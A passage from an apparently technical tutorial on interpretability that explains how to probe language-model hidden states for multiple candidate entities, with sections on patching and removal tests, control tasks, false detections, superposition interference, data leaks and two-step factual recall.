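Mohl, Caruso and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity of a Bayesian single trial analysis*, then tested the method on simulated neurons with known behaviour. With rates of 20 and 50 spikes per second and 20 trials per condition, the method correctly classified 100 of 100 mixtures, 99 of 100 intermediates, 97 of 100 "outside" cases and 90 of 100 "single" cases. With rates of 20 and 30 spikes per second, its classifications were much less certain, even with 50 trials per condition.

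Language-model researchers can use the same design with detector scores in place of spike counts. If each state contains one word, the scores on two-candidate prompts should match the scores from the one-candidate prompts. Detector scores don't follow a Poisson distribution, so researchers should use the score distributions measured on the one-candidate prompts. A model computes practically the same hidden state every time it reads the same text, unlike a neuron, whose response to the same sound varies from trial to trial. The trials therefore have to be different texts, or different sampled runs where the model writes or reasons before the point of interest.

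The test probably needs more prompts than the 20 trials in the simulation, though prompts are much easier to collect than recordings from monkeys. Rates of 20 and 50 are about five standard deviations apart, and rates of 20 and 30 about two. If detector scores follow normal distributions of equal width, 90% hits and 10% false alarms imply a separation of 2.6 standard deviations, which is closer to the harder case of 20 and 30.

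A simpler option is to check whether the scores have two peaks. *Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex Alternate between Responses to Multiple Stimuli* used such tests on another visual area and found multiple peaks more often when several stimuli were present. But an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart, so a single peak doesn't rule out a mixture.

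Correlations are another check. Jun, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinated multiplexing of information about separate objects in visual cortex*, reasoned that if neurons switch between two objects together, those that prefer the same object should be active together, while those that prefer different objects should be active at different times. Among neurons with clear signs of switching, the median correlation was +0.49 for pairs with the same preference and −0.14 for pairs with different preferences. The analogous quantity for hidden states is the correlation between the wug and zug detectors across the two-candidate prompts. With the earlier hit and false-alarm rates, it is −0.64 if half the states contain only wug and half contain only zug, and 0 if every state contains both words. This test requires yes/no detectors, because a softmax pushes the correlation below zero by itself.

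The neuroscience test doesn't replace joint detection, because a single score that measures "more wug or more zug" takes an intermediate value whether a state contains both words or neither. The test can reject a mixture, but the two separate detectors are still needed to find out what the intermediate states contain.

### Following candidates across layers and steps

So far the test covers one layer and one position. To detect sequential representation or early commitment, the researcher repeats it at every layer and reasoning step and keeps each example's results separate.

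| Possibility | After layer 16 | After layer 20 | After layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous representation | Wug and zug | Wug and zug | Wug and zug |
| Sequential representation | Neither | Wug | Zug |
| Early commitment | Wug | Wug | Wug |
| Late commitment | Wug and zug | Wug and zug | Wug |
| Mixture across examples | Wug in some examples, zug in others | The same word as before in each example | The same word as before in each example |

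In the sequential case, both detectors fire in only 9% of examples after layer 20 and in 9% after layer 24. Suppose the researcher instead counts a word as present if its detector fires after either layer. If the errors are independent, each word then counts as present in 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 91% of examples and both words in 83%, slightly more than the 81% expected if a single state contains both. Averaging the hidden states over layers or token positions before applying a probe has a similar effect, because the average of a wug state and a zug state contains some of each.

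Averaging over many examples can hide a switch even at a single layer. Suppose every example changes abruptly from wug to zug, but at different layers between 18 and 26. The average curve for wug then falls gradually while the curve for zug rises, and they cross at 0.5 around layer 22. The model appears to hold both words at once, although no individual state does. Plotting individual examples reveals the abrupt changes.

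A purely sequential pattern across layers also requires some component to cancel the wug part of the vector. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so without cancellation the state contains both words once a later layer adds zug, from layer 24 on. A switch between token positions or reasoning steps needs no cancellation, because each has its own vector. Even without cancellation, a wug detector could stop firing because later layers encode wug in a different direction. Each layer therefore needs its own detectors, with hit rates measured on the one-candidate prompts.

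Caruso and colleagues faced a similar problem with time. Their "intermediate" neurons could have a stable rate or could switch so quickly that each trial included both sounds. They therefore fitted a weight that can change during the trial:

λ(AB, t) = α(t) λ(A, t) + (1 − α(t)) λ(B, t)

If α stays near 0.5 over time, the result fits true averaging, and if α swings up and down, it fits alternation. For a language model, the layer or reasoning step can replace time t. If a score averages 4 on wug-only prompts and −4 on zug-only prompts at some layer, a score of 2 at that layer corresponds to a weight of 0.75 for wug.

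It is hard to tell when a model commits to an answer because the result can depend on how its internal state is read. Li and colleagues studied models that reason in six continuous vectors before they answer, and computed the smaller of the probabilities for yes and no at each step. This value is close to zero if one answer dominates. When they scored both answers in a fixed answer template, the value was low at every step, as if the model had committed early. When they read the vector in a context written for the purpose, the value was clearly higher and dropped only at the last step. They take this as evidence that the vectors keep information about the alternative after the output has tilted towards one answer. That may be right, but because the two probabilities add up to one, a vague reading also raises the smaller one. Questions that the model always answers the same way would be a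 useful comparison, since a high value for those too would mean that the reading is vague.

They also stopped the reasoning after each step and recorded the first step at which the model gave the correct answer. Of the commonsense questions the model could solve, it solved most within the first few steps, while the share of school mathematics questions solved often kept rising until the sixth. This measures when the correct answer first appears, not when the model commits to it. In the published curve, a question remains counted as solved after its first correct answer, so the curve can never fall. On yes-or-no questions, a model that alternated between the two answers would reach 100% after two steps.

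### Calibration with states of known content

If the detectors never fire together on the two-candidate prompts, there may be no state that contains both words, or the detectors may fail to fire together on such states. The researcher can find out which by testing the detectors on states with known content.

A researcher can easily construct a mixture across examples by pooling fifty states from wug-only prompts with fifty from zug-only prompts. The full analysis should then report a mixture. Mohl and colleagues did the equivalent with their simulated neurons, and also tried cases that fit none of the four models exactly. When the simulated neurons switched between rates close to the single-sound rates (90% similarity), the method still classified them as mixtures. At 80% similarity, it began to label many of them as intermediate. Incomplete switching can therefore be mistaken for a stable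 blend, and a researcher working with hidden states should find the similarity at which their own detectors begin to make this error.

States that contain both words are harder to make. The obvious approach is to average a wug state and a zug state, but this doesn't work well with linear detectors. Suppose each detector gives a score of 4 when its word is present and −4 when it is absent. The linear score of an average is the average of the scores, so both detectors give the averaged state a score of 0, which means a probability of 50%. The averaging has halved the signal for each word. A better construction uses a state from the prompts that support neither word:

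h(both) = h(wug) + h(zug) − h(neither)

The wug detector now gives 4 + (−4) − (−4) = 4, and so does the zug detector. For linear detectors, this result follows from the arithmetic alone, so it provides little new evidence about real states. The constructed state is more useful for checking a nonlinear probe, or for running the model's remaining layers on it to see whether both words survive.

Another option is to mix the words at the input. In the Soft Thinking method, which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues examined, the model's next input is a weighted sum of the vectors of all tokens, with the predicted probabilities p(k) as weights:

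e(mixed) = sum of p(k) e(k) over all tokens k

To calibrate the detectors, a researcher can use "forced superposition" and mix the vectors of two chosen words with weights of 0.5 each. If the detectors find both words in the first layers and only one later, the model has probably dropped the other, since the same method worked at the start. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced the mixed vectors in QwQ-32B with the vector of the most probable token, the hidden states hardly changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. However, the weights in these mixtures had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, about the same as a 96% to 4% split between two tokens, while an even split has 0.69 nats. The replacement therefore changed the vectors only slightly, and calibration needs more balanced mixtures.

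Artificial states of either kind may be unlike anything the model produces by itself, and the later layers, which are nonlinear, may process them in unusual ways. The model may also encode two entities differently from the sum of two single-entity states. In Bogdan and Lindsey's work, for example, the current and previous characters have largely separate sets of directions, so adding two "current character" states wouldn't reproduce a state that contains one of each. Failure on an artificial state is a reason to doubt the detectors, but success doesn't guarantee that they work on natural states.

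### Removing, patching and steering one candidate

Joint detection can show that a state contains two candidates, but not that the model uses them. For this the researcher has to change the state and let the model continue from there. Let P be a matrix whose columns are directions of length one, at right angles to one another, that encode a candidate. Then PPᵀx is the part of a vector x that lies in these directions. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, define removal and patching in this way, with h̄ as the average hidden state:

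| Intervention | New hidden state | What a change in the output suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | h − PPᵀ(h − h̄) | The output depends on this part of the state |
| Patching | h + PPᵀ(h(donor) − h) | This part, taken from another run, is enough to move the output |
| Steering | h + c·v | Later layers respond to the direction v, with strength c |

Researchers also patch entire hidden states, but then everything that differs between the two runs changes at once. To test whether two candidates are both in use, they have to change one candidate at a time.

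Suppose the model has to name a category to which Rex belongs, and gives wug a probability of 0.50, zug 0.40 and all other words together 0.10. If removing the part of the representation that encodes zug lowers zug's probability to 0.02 and affects nothing else, wug rises to 0.82 and the other words to 0.16, keeping their ratio of five to one. If wug's probability falls as well, the removal has probably damaged something that both words share. A stricter test replaces the zug part with the part that encodes the second category in a prompt where Rex is a wug and a fen. Fen should then take over zug's 0.40 while wug stays near 0.50.

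Averages can be misleading here, as they were for detection. Suppose the output is half wug and half zug over 100 prompts, and removing the zug part lowers the average probability of zug from 0.5 to nearly zero. This could happen if every state contains both words, or if fifty states contain only zug and the other fifty contain only wug. Performing both removals separately on each example can distinguish these cases. If every state contains both words and the model uses them, each removal changes the output of every example, whereas in a mixture only one of the two removals affects any given example.

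Steering provides the weakest evidence of the three about the original state. If a researcher adds a zug direction and the model then outputs "zug", the later layers can evidently turn that direction into the word, but the original state may not have represented zug at all.

### Information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used removal to test whether probe accuracy indicates what a model uses. They studied BERT, an older language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from the hidden states, removed the directions it used, and repeated this with new classifiers until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the cleaned states through the remaining layers or the output matrix and measured how often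 BERT still predicted the right word. Without any removal, it did so about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
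| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes read phrase boundaries well, but removing this information doesn't hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in an earlier layer. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy and the effect of removal were practically uncorrelated, though six is too few to measure a correlation well. Still, the phrase boundary result alone shows that information a probe can read may be irrelevant to an output.

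The last column of the table is a control, because removing any directions can lower accuracy. Removing the part of speech lowers accuracy far more than removing the same number of random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. The result for grammatical relations is much less clear, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the model and retrained the part that predicts words. Accuracy recovered fully for the other properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal had also destroyed unrelated information.

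With several candidates, the researcher has to start the procedure from a yes/no detector for one word, because a classifier for "which category does Rex belong to?" would lead to the removal of wug and zug together. After zug is removed, a newly trained zug detector should fail, and the wug detector should keep its old hit rate. The researcher can attribute a change in the output to zug in particular only if both conditions hold.

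### Why removal and patching can disagree

If removing a candidate's representation has no effect, that doesn't prove the model didn't use the candidate. The words "wug" and "zug" are still in the prompt, and later tokens can retrieve them through attention. The model may also have several internal routes to the same answer and use another when the researcher blocks one. Barez and colleagues describe patching as the complementary test, because it tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

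Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, applied both methods to models that reason in continuous vectors. For patching, they run the model on the original problem, then on a problem with a different answer, and then on the second problem again with one part of its hidden states taken from the first run. They measure how far this restores the original output distribution:

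effect = 1 − KL(patched) / KL(unpatched)

Both KL divergences measure the distance from the original output, and the effect is the fraction of that distance the patch removes. If the divergence is 2.0 without the patch and 0.5 with it, the effect is 0.75; complete recovery gives 1. In one model, patching all the reasoning vectors together restored the original output better than patching the prompt did, so the vectors clearly influenced the answer when they were present. Yet removing them raised the model's accuracy on arithmetic from 30.8% to 39.1%.

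Patching can err in the opposite direction, because the inserted content may activate a route to the output that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Kumar and colleagues compare each intervention with the average effect of five random sets of directions of the same size, but they acknowledge that this comparison can't rule out such dormant routes. Agreement between removal and patching is therefore better evidence than either result alone.

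Kumar and colleagues' own study shows how large the gap can be between what is readable from a model's states and what the model can be shown to use. They examined how three models do two-digit addition and multiplication, looking for 108 concepts such as carried digits and sums. The concept was readable from the model's states in 89% of the combinations of model, task, layer and concept. But a probe can succeed by reading a related concept instead. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the digit 1 may be reading the 21. Kumar and colleagues therefore removed the related concepts and checked whether the geometric pattern the probe had found became clearer, which it did in only 19% of 1,330 cases. They also required strong evidence for the type of pattern, or at least for a family of similar types, and a clear change in the model's score for the correct answer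 when the pattern was removed. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases met all the requirements.

That number depends on strict thresholds, and arithmetic may not be typical of how models handle people or places. A comparison within the study depends less on the exact thresholds. Removing a pattern affected the output in 41% of cases where the pattern belonged to the concept itself and 42% of cases where it came from a related concept. A researcher can therefore show that a detector reads zug, rather than something correlated with it, without knowing whether the model uses zug.

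## What makes a probe find entities that are absent or miss ones that are present?

A detector for "zug" can fire for reasons unrelated to Rex being a zug, and it can fail to fire even when the model has linked Rex to "zug". Most of these errors are easy to reproduce with a small example, and most are easy to fix.

### A probe that learns the task itself

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to name a landmark's city from the hidden state at the landmark's name, and the probe is right 97% of the time. This could mean that the model retrieves the city and writes it into the state, or that the probe has memorised which city goes with each landmark. The state also identifies the landmark, so a probe trained on a hundred sentences with "Louvre" labelled "Paris" can memorise the pair and answer "Paris" at the next "Louvre", even if the model had no information about where the museum is.

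Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same type of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. In the landmark example, the researcher might assign the Louvre to Lima in every sentence and check how often the probe learns to answer "Lima".

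Hewitt and Liang predicted the part of speech (45 classes) from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task. But the large network does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain such probes, but it didn't reliably help.

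Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but had higher selectivity on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because word identities are easier to read there.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy. They want to know how much a hidden state reduces uncertainty about a label. Any probe gives only a lower bound on this reduction, so they recommend the most accurate probe, however complex. They also object that a lookup table is ideal for solving a control task, so selectivity rewards probes for memorising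 poorly, even though memorising is part of knowing a language.

A model computes its hidden states from the text, so the states can't contain more information about the label than the text does. If every text produces different states, they contain exactly as much. As Pimentel and colleagues point out, a perfect probe would therefore find the same information in every such model, and we would learn nothing about any of them. They conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, but they don't offer a measure of it. This seems to favour simple probes for testing whether a state represents an entity, because later layers can more plausibly use what a simple probe can read.

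*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that has to memorise many separate cases needs many bits, even if its accuracy is high.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels are a reliable control. Its method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. A state that identifies a word contains everything needed to look up that word's random label, so success on the control task doesn't come from the probe alone.

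Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for properties of a whole sentence. Whether Rex is a zug depends on the whole prompt, so random labels for single words would be a poor control.

Newer work designs controls around the specific shortcut available in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at early positions than at late ones, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can exploit position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but the labels no longer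 match the individual states.

The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 is chance). The real probes' AUROC was higher than the shuffled probes' by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A researcher studying wugs and zugs could likewise shuffle the labels among prompts with the same length and sentence order.

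### Names that are readable because they are in the prompt

A good enough probe can find "zug" in any prompt that mentions zugs if hidden states contain whatever the text contains. The four prompts in the previous section control for this because they each mention both words. Where such matched prompts aren't available, the researcher can train a classifier on the words of the prompt alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this with the same classifier type and data splits as the real probe. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls for the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts. If a classifier trained on word counts reaches 85% accuracy and the probe reaches 88%, the probe's accuracy is little evidence that the model has inferred anything.

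Words in a prompt can also bring an associated entity into the hidden state without naming it. For example, "Eiffel Tower" may bring in France when the prompt is "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" The same could happen with "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?", where France is irrelevant. If a probe finds France equally often for both questions, the result doesn't show that the model retrieves France as a step towards the capital.

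A model with random weights is another baseline, because it has learned nothing but still passes traces of its input tokens from layer to layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained a simple probe on hidden states from a randomly initialised BERT to tell positive from negative film reviews, and the probe beat chance. The paper recommends comparing every probe on a trained model with probes on randomised versions of the same model.

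### Fifty candidates and a thousand hidden states

The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests.

Testing for many entities at once can produce many false detections. Suppose 50 candidates are all absent from a hidden state and each detector has a false-alarm rate of 10%. On average, five detectors fire. If their errors are independent, two or more fire in 97% of such states, so nearly every state appears to represent more than one entity. If two more candidates were present and each was detected 90% of the time, they would add 1.8 detections on average, and only about a quarter of all detections would be correct.

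The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false detection below 5% across 50 candidates, each detector needs a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This stricter threshold makes detectors miss more entities that are present. If the scores follow normal distributions of equal width, a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate drops to a 30% hit rate, and two such detectors both detect their entities in only 9% of the states that contain both. A milder correction limits the share of false findings among all findings. Kumar and colleagues hold this share at 5% when they test which pairs of concepts overlap.

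Layers and positions multiply the tests again. Over the 1,280 hidden states of a 20-token question in QwQ-32B, even a 0.1% false-alarm rate produces about 1.3 false detections per absent entity. Neighbouring layers are similar, however, so the tests aren't independent, and dividing by 1,280 would be too strict. Repeating the analysis on shuffled labels or randomised models avoids this problem. For B repetitions, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the formula

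p = (1 + number of repetitions that score at least as high as the real analysis) / (B + 1)

In each repetition, the researcher should rerun the whole search and record the highest score over all candidates and layers. Comparing the real maximum with these maxima accounts for the number of tests, so there is no need to divide the significance threshold by that number. The smallest possible p is 0.048 with 20 repetitions and 0.0099 with 100.

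### Overlapping directions

A detector can respond to the wrong entity even without memorising or leakage. Suppose the directions for entities A and B have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, and a hidden state contains only B, at strength 1. B's detector outputs 1 and A's outputs 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 marks both entities as present.

The two readings together contain enough information to correct the error. If a and b are the strengths of A and B, then

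reading of A = a + 0.6 b

reading of B = 0.6 a + b

For readings of 0.6 and 1, the only solution is a = 0 and b = 1. If both entities were present at strength 1, both readings would be 1.6.

A trained linear probe can learn this correction because it doesn't have to read along the direction the model uses to represent the entity. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it. To avoid interference, the reading vector for A only has to be at right angles to the representing vector for B. In the example, reading with (A − 0.6 B) / 0.64 gives 1 for A and 0 for B. But the probe can learn to ignore B only if B occurs in its training texts both with and without A. The correction also multiplies noise by 1.25 at a cosine of 0.6 and by 3.2 at 0.95, so it helps little when the two directions almost coincide.

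Random directions hardly interfere. In d dimensions, two of them typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is as likely to be negative as positive. If k entities are present at strength 1, the other k − 1 disturb the reading of each by about

√((k − 1) / d)

because their contributions partly cancel. For k = 10 and d = 4,096 this is 0.047. The reading of an absent entity collects interference from all k entities, which gives √(k / d), or 0.049. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) links these two cases to the two kinds of error. Interference on an absent entity can produce a false detection, and interference on a present one can hide it.

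When many candidates are absent, the largest disturbance matters more than the typical one. Among N absent candidates, the largest is about √(2 ln N) times the typical size, a factor that also appears in the analysis of *The Ball and the Box* (2026). For 50,000 names, the largest disturbance is about 0.23, well below a threshold of 0.5.

Fitting many directions into a limited number of dimensions doesn't force them much closer together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a lower bound on the largest overlap between directions in any set, which is only 0.015 for 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.6 between two entities' directions therefore suggests that the entities have something in common.

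Related entities interfere with one another more than random ones do because their overlaps are mostly positive and add up. Suppose all colour directions have a cosine of 0.3 with one another because they share a "colour" part. When yellow and brown are present, purple scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, although it is absent. With random directions, it would typically score 0.02. With nine colours present, an absent tenth scores 2.7, more than a colour scores when it is the only one present. This is a realistic concern, since 78% to 91% of Kumar and colleagues' arithmetic concept pairs overlapped more than chance would predict.

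Rival answers to one question might be especially hard to separate. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) observes that small trained networks represent features that often occur together with little overlap, but have more overlap between features that rarely do. If large models do the same, they may give overlapping directions to answers that normally exclude each other, which would make those answers hard to tell apart in the unusual case where a state contains two of them. Researchers should therefore test their detectors on absent entities of the same category, such as purple, and not only on unrelated words. Subtracting the average colour direction before reading also removes much of what the colour directions share.

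### Names that share a first token

The logit lens can't distinguish "New York" from "New Delhi" if both begin with the token "New". A researcher may therefore credit New Delhi when a state contains only New York, and the two look like one candidate when the state contains both.

The usual remedy is to choose one-token names. Bogdan and Lindsey draw names and traits from lists of 20 one-token words when they test how the model answers questions about characters. Kumar and colleagues keep only problems whose answer is one token in all three of their models, which leaves all 10,000 addition problems but only 3,023 of the multiplications, so the results hold for a selected part of the task. Lists of one-token names have a similar bias, probably towards common names. If longer names are necessary, the candidates should at least begin with different tokens, and no candidate should be the beginning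 of another.

### Leaks between training and test data

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a data leak that made a probe look worse than it was. The dataset consists of pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. A random split often put one text in the training set and its twin in the test set. The probe then tended to give the test text its twin's label, and its accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, well below chance. Keeping both texts of each pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 56%.

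Leaks raise accuracy when the near-copies have the same label, so they may go unnoticed. The remedy is to split the data by groups of related texts instead of by single texts. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) keeps together all sentences with the same template context, as well as pairs that differ only in the group they mention. Likewise, the four versions of a wug and zug prompt belong on the same side of the split.

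Entities can also leak from the training data into the test data. If the Louvre appears in both, the landmark probe can succeed by memorising it. Testing the probe only on landmarks it wasn't trained on rules this out. A probe with one detector per entity can't be tested this way, because an unseen entity has no detector, so it has to be tested on new sentence patterns instead.

Choosing the best layer on the test data is a subtler leak. Suppose a probe does no better than chance at any of 64 layers, and the researcher tests it on 100 yes/no examples. Accuracy at each layer varies around 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the layers were independent, the best one would reach about 62%. Similarity between layers reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. The researcher should choose the layer, threshold and type of probe on a separate validation set, and use the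 test set once.

### Why a probe misses an entity that is present

A probe may miss an entity because the model encodes it in a different slot, as with the current and previous characters in Bogdan and Lindsey's stories. If the "tall" directions for the two slots had a cosine similarity of 0.1, a detector trained on the current character would score the previous character's tallness as 0.1 instead of 1. Training on both kinds of positions, or using a multi-slot probe, avoids this.

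The model may also encode an entity's presence non-linearly. Suppose one number in the hidden state is +2 or −2 when zug is present, depending on the context, and 0 when it is absent. A linear detector has only one threshold along this direction, so it can separate either +2 or −2 from 0, but not both. A network with a hidden layer can separate both.

Repeating the analysis with a small network can test whether a linear probe scores poorly because it is too simple. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found little difference between the two. The network was 96.9% accurate where the linear probe was 96.1% accurate, and 52.5% accurate where the linear probe was 56.0% accurate. The linear probe's low scores were therefore probably not due to its simplicity. If a network does find more than a linear probe, it needs its own control task, because networks memorise more easily.

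Sometimes no probe can detect the entities because the model's representation has lost the information. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share one dimension, one adding 1 and the other subtracting 1. If the features are rarely active together, a suitable non-linear probe recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear probe explains only half of the variance of each. But when both are active, they cancel to 0, the same value as when neither is. If a model encoded two entities this way, no probe could distinguish both being present from both being absent.

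The researcher may also probe the wrong layer or position. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probed vision-language models for the letter of the answer. The probe's selectivity was above 25 percentage points at one position but below 10 at the position where the model feeds a reasoning vector back into itself, so a researcher who probed only the second position would have missed the answer. For names of several tokens, the last token is usually the better place to probe, because after "New" the name could still be "New York" or "New Delhi".

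Software bugs can also change a probe's results. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports a run in which the code inserted the beginning-of-text marker twice, and the probe on a Mistral model performed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.534. Removing the duplicate changed both the selected layer and the score.

Too little training data has a similar effect. With 5,120 numbers per hidden state and 100 training examples, a linear probe can almost always fit any set of training labels perfectly and still fail on new examples. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's hidden states with fixed word vectors that ignore context. In principle, the hidden states contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech, because they also identify the word. Yet in six of eleven languages the probes extracted no more from BERT than from the word vectors, and in Turkish they extracted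 noticeably less. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data. Training on a quarter, half and all of the examples shows whether accuracy is still rising as data is added. Kumar and colleagues exclude any value with fewer than 30 examples.

### What a null result means

*Excess Separability* states that a failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at the chosen place. Even that conclusion assumes the probe had enough training data. Belinkov quotes early studies that went further and took low probe accuracy as a sign that the information was absent.

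A null result is informative when the researcher knows how likely the test was to detect the effect. Suppose two detectors never fire together in 100 two-candidate prompts. The true rate of joint detection is then below 3%, with 95% confidence. If the detectors have independent errors and hit rates of 90%, as before, they jointly detect 81% of states that contain both entities, so at most about 4% of states contain both in a form the detectors can read. With the stricter threshold for 50 candidates, they jointly detect only 9% of such states, so up to about a third of all states could contain both despite the same null result.

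Null results from interventions are just as ambiguous. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read the carried digits in addition from a model's hidden states, but patching states between 64 pairs of problems with opposite carries never produced the predicted answer. Dalton suggests that the code may be distributed or non-linear, but also that the location may have been poorly chosen, the optimisation may have been imperfect, or carries may be the wrong description of what the model computes.

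### A checklist for positive and null results

A positive result supports the claim that a hidden state contains information about a particular entity if:

- the probe clearly beats a control with the same shortcuts, a classifier that sees only the words, and a probe on a randomised model;
- the detector stays silent for related entities that are absent, including those that the prompt mentions;
- no near-copies of the test prompts were in the training data, and the researcher chose the layer and threshold without the test data;
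- the error rate takes into account all candidates, layers and positions in the search.

It doesn't show that the model uses the entity, which requires a causal test.

A null result supports the claim that this type of probe can't read the entity in more than a stated share of states, at the layers and positions tested, if:

- the same detectors find the entity in states that are known to contain it, at the same positions and with the same threshold;
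- accuracy has stopped rising with more training data;
- a non-linear probe and a probe for other slots find nothing more.

It doesn't show that the model has no representation of the entity anywhere.

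## Does a model consider several intermediate answers to a two-step question?

The possible explanations for the banana question apply to other two-step questions. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model could retrieve John Lennon as the bridge entity and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. It could also recall Ono directly, or retrieve several performers, with Lennon as the strongest candidate, and look up a spouse for each.

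These accounts lead to different predictions. If the model uses a single bridge entity, Lennon should become readable in the hidden states before Ono does, and replacing his representation with another singer's should change the answer to that singer's spouse. If the model recalls the answer directly, Lennon may never become readable, and replacing his representation should make no difference. If the model processes several performers in parallel, one hidden state should contain more than one of them, and removing a weaker candidate should lower the score of that performer's spouse without changing Ono's score.

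### Predicting the final answers from the intermediate ones

Shalev and colleagues argued for parallel processing in 2024. They used Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Llama-3 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion), which are now old and were small even then. Their 6,547 prompts all ask about the country where a famous person was born, and this intermediate answer is always one of 117 countries. The 14 types of question ask for the country's capital, currency, calling code, name in Russian and so on. For Frida Kahlo, the prompt would ask for the calling code of her birthplace and end with "The calling code is +", so that the next token should be the first digit, 5.

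They applied the logit lens after every layer and kept the raw scores, before the softmax. This gives a list of 117 country scores, a1, and a list of scores for all possible final answers, a2. Their hypothesis is that, for each type of question, a single matrix Q turns the first list into the second:

a2 (last layer) = Q · a1 (middle layer)

For questions about capitals, Q should link Mexico to Mexico City and France to Paris, whoever the question is about. They estimated Q by linear regression on four fifths of the prompts, predicted the final scores for the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every prompt. R² is the share of the variation in a final answer's score across prompts that the prediction explains.

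From about two thirds of the way through the layers, the mean R² over the 14 types was above 0.5 in all four models. It varied a lot between types:

| Question about the country | R², real people (range over the four models) | R², fictitious people (range over the four models) |
|---|---|---|
| Calling code | 0.56–0.86 | 0.40–0.68 |
| Currency symbol | 0.68–0.78 | 0.40–0.58 |
| Capital | 0.39–0.60 | 0.19–0.48 |
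| Name in Urdu | 0.36–0.62 | 0.06–0.41 |
| Name in Russian | 0.22–0.46 | 0.22–0.50 |
| Mean of all 14 types | 0.53–0.61 | 0.31–0.45 |

On average, the middle-layer scores for the countries predicted the final answers better than the middle-layer scores for the answers themselves. So information about the country becomes readable before the answer does.

The second column of results comes from 100 invented names, such as Scarlett Evans. Shalev and colleagues estimated Q on real people and applied it to the invented ones without refitting. The model can't have stored Scarlett Evans's birthplace, but the country scores still predicted part of the variation in the model's final scores. The researchers also asked about unlikely facts, such as the colour of a celebrity's favourite fruit. For these questions they fitted new matrices and obtained an R² between 0.27 and 0.56, depending on the model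 and question.

### The handover and the matching order

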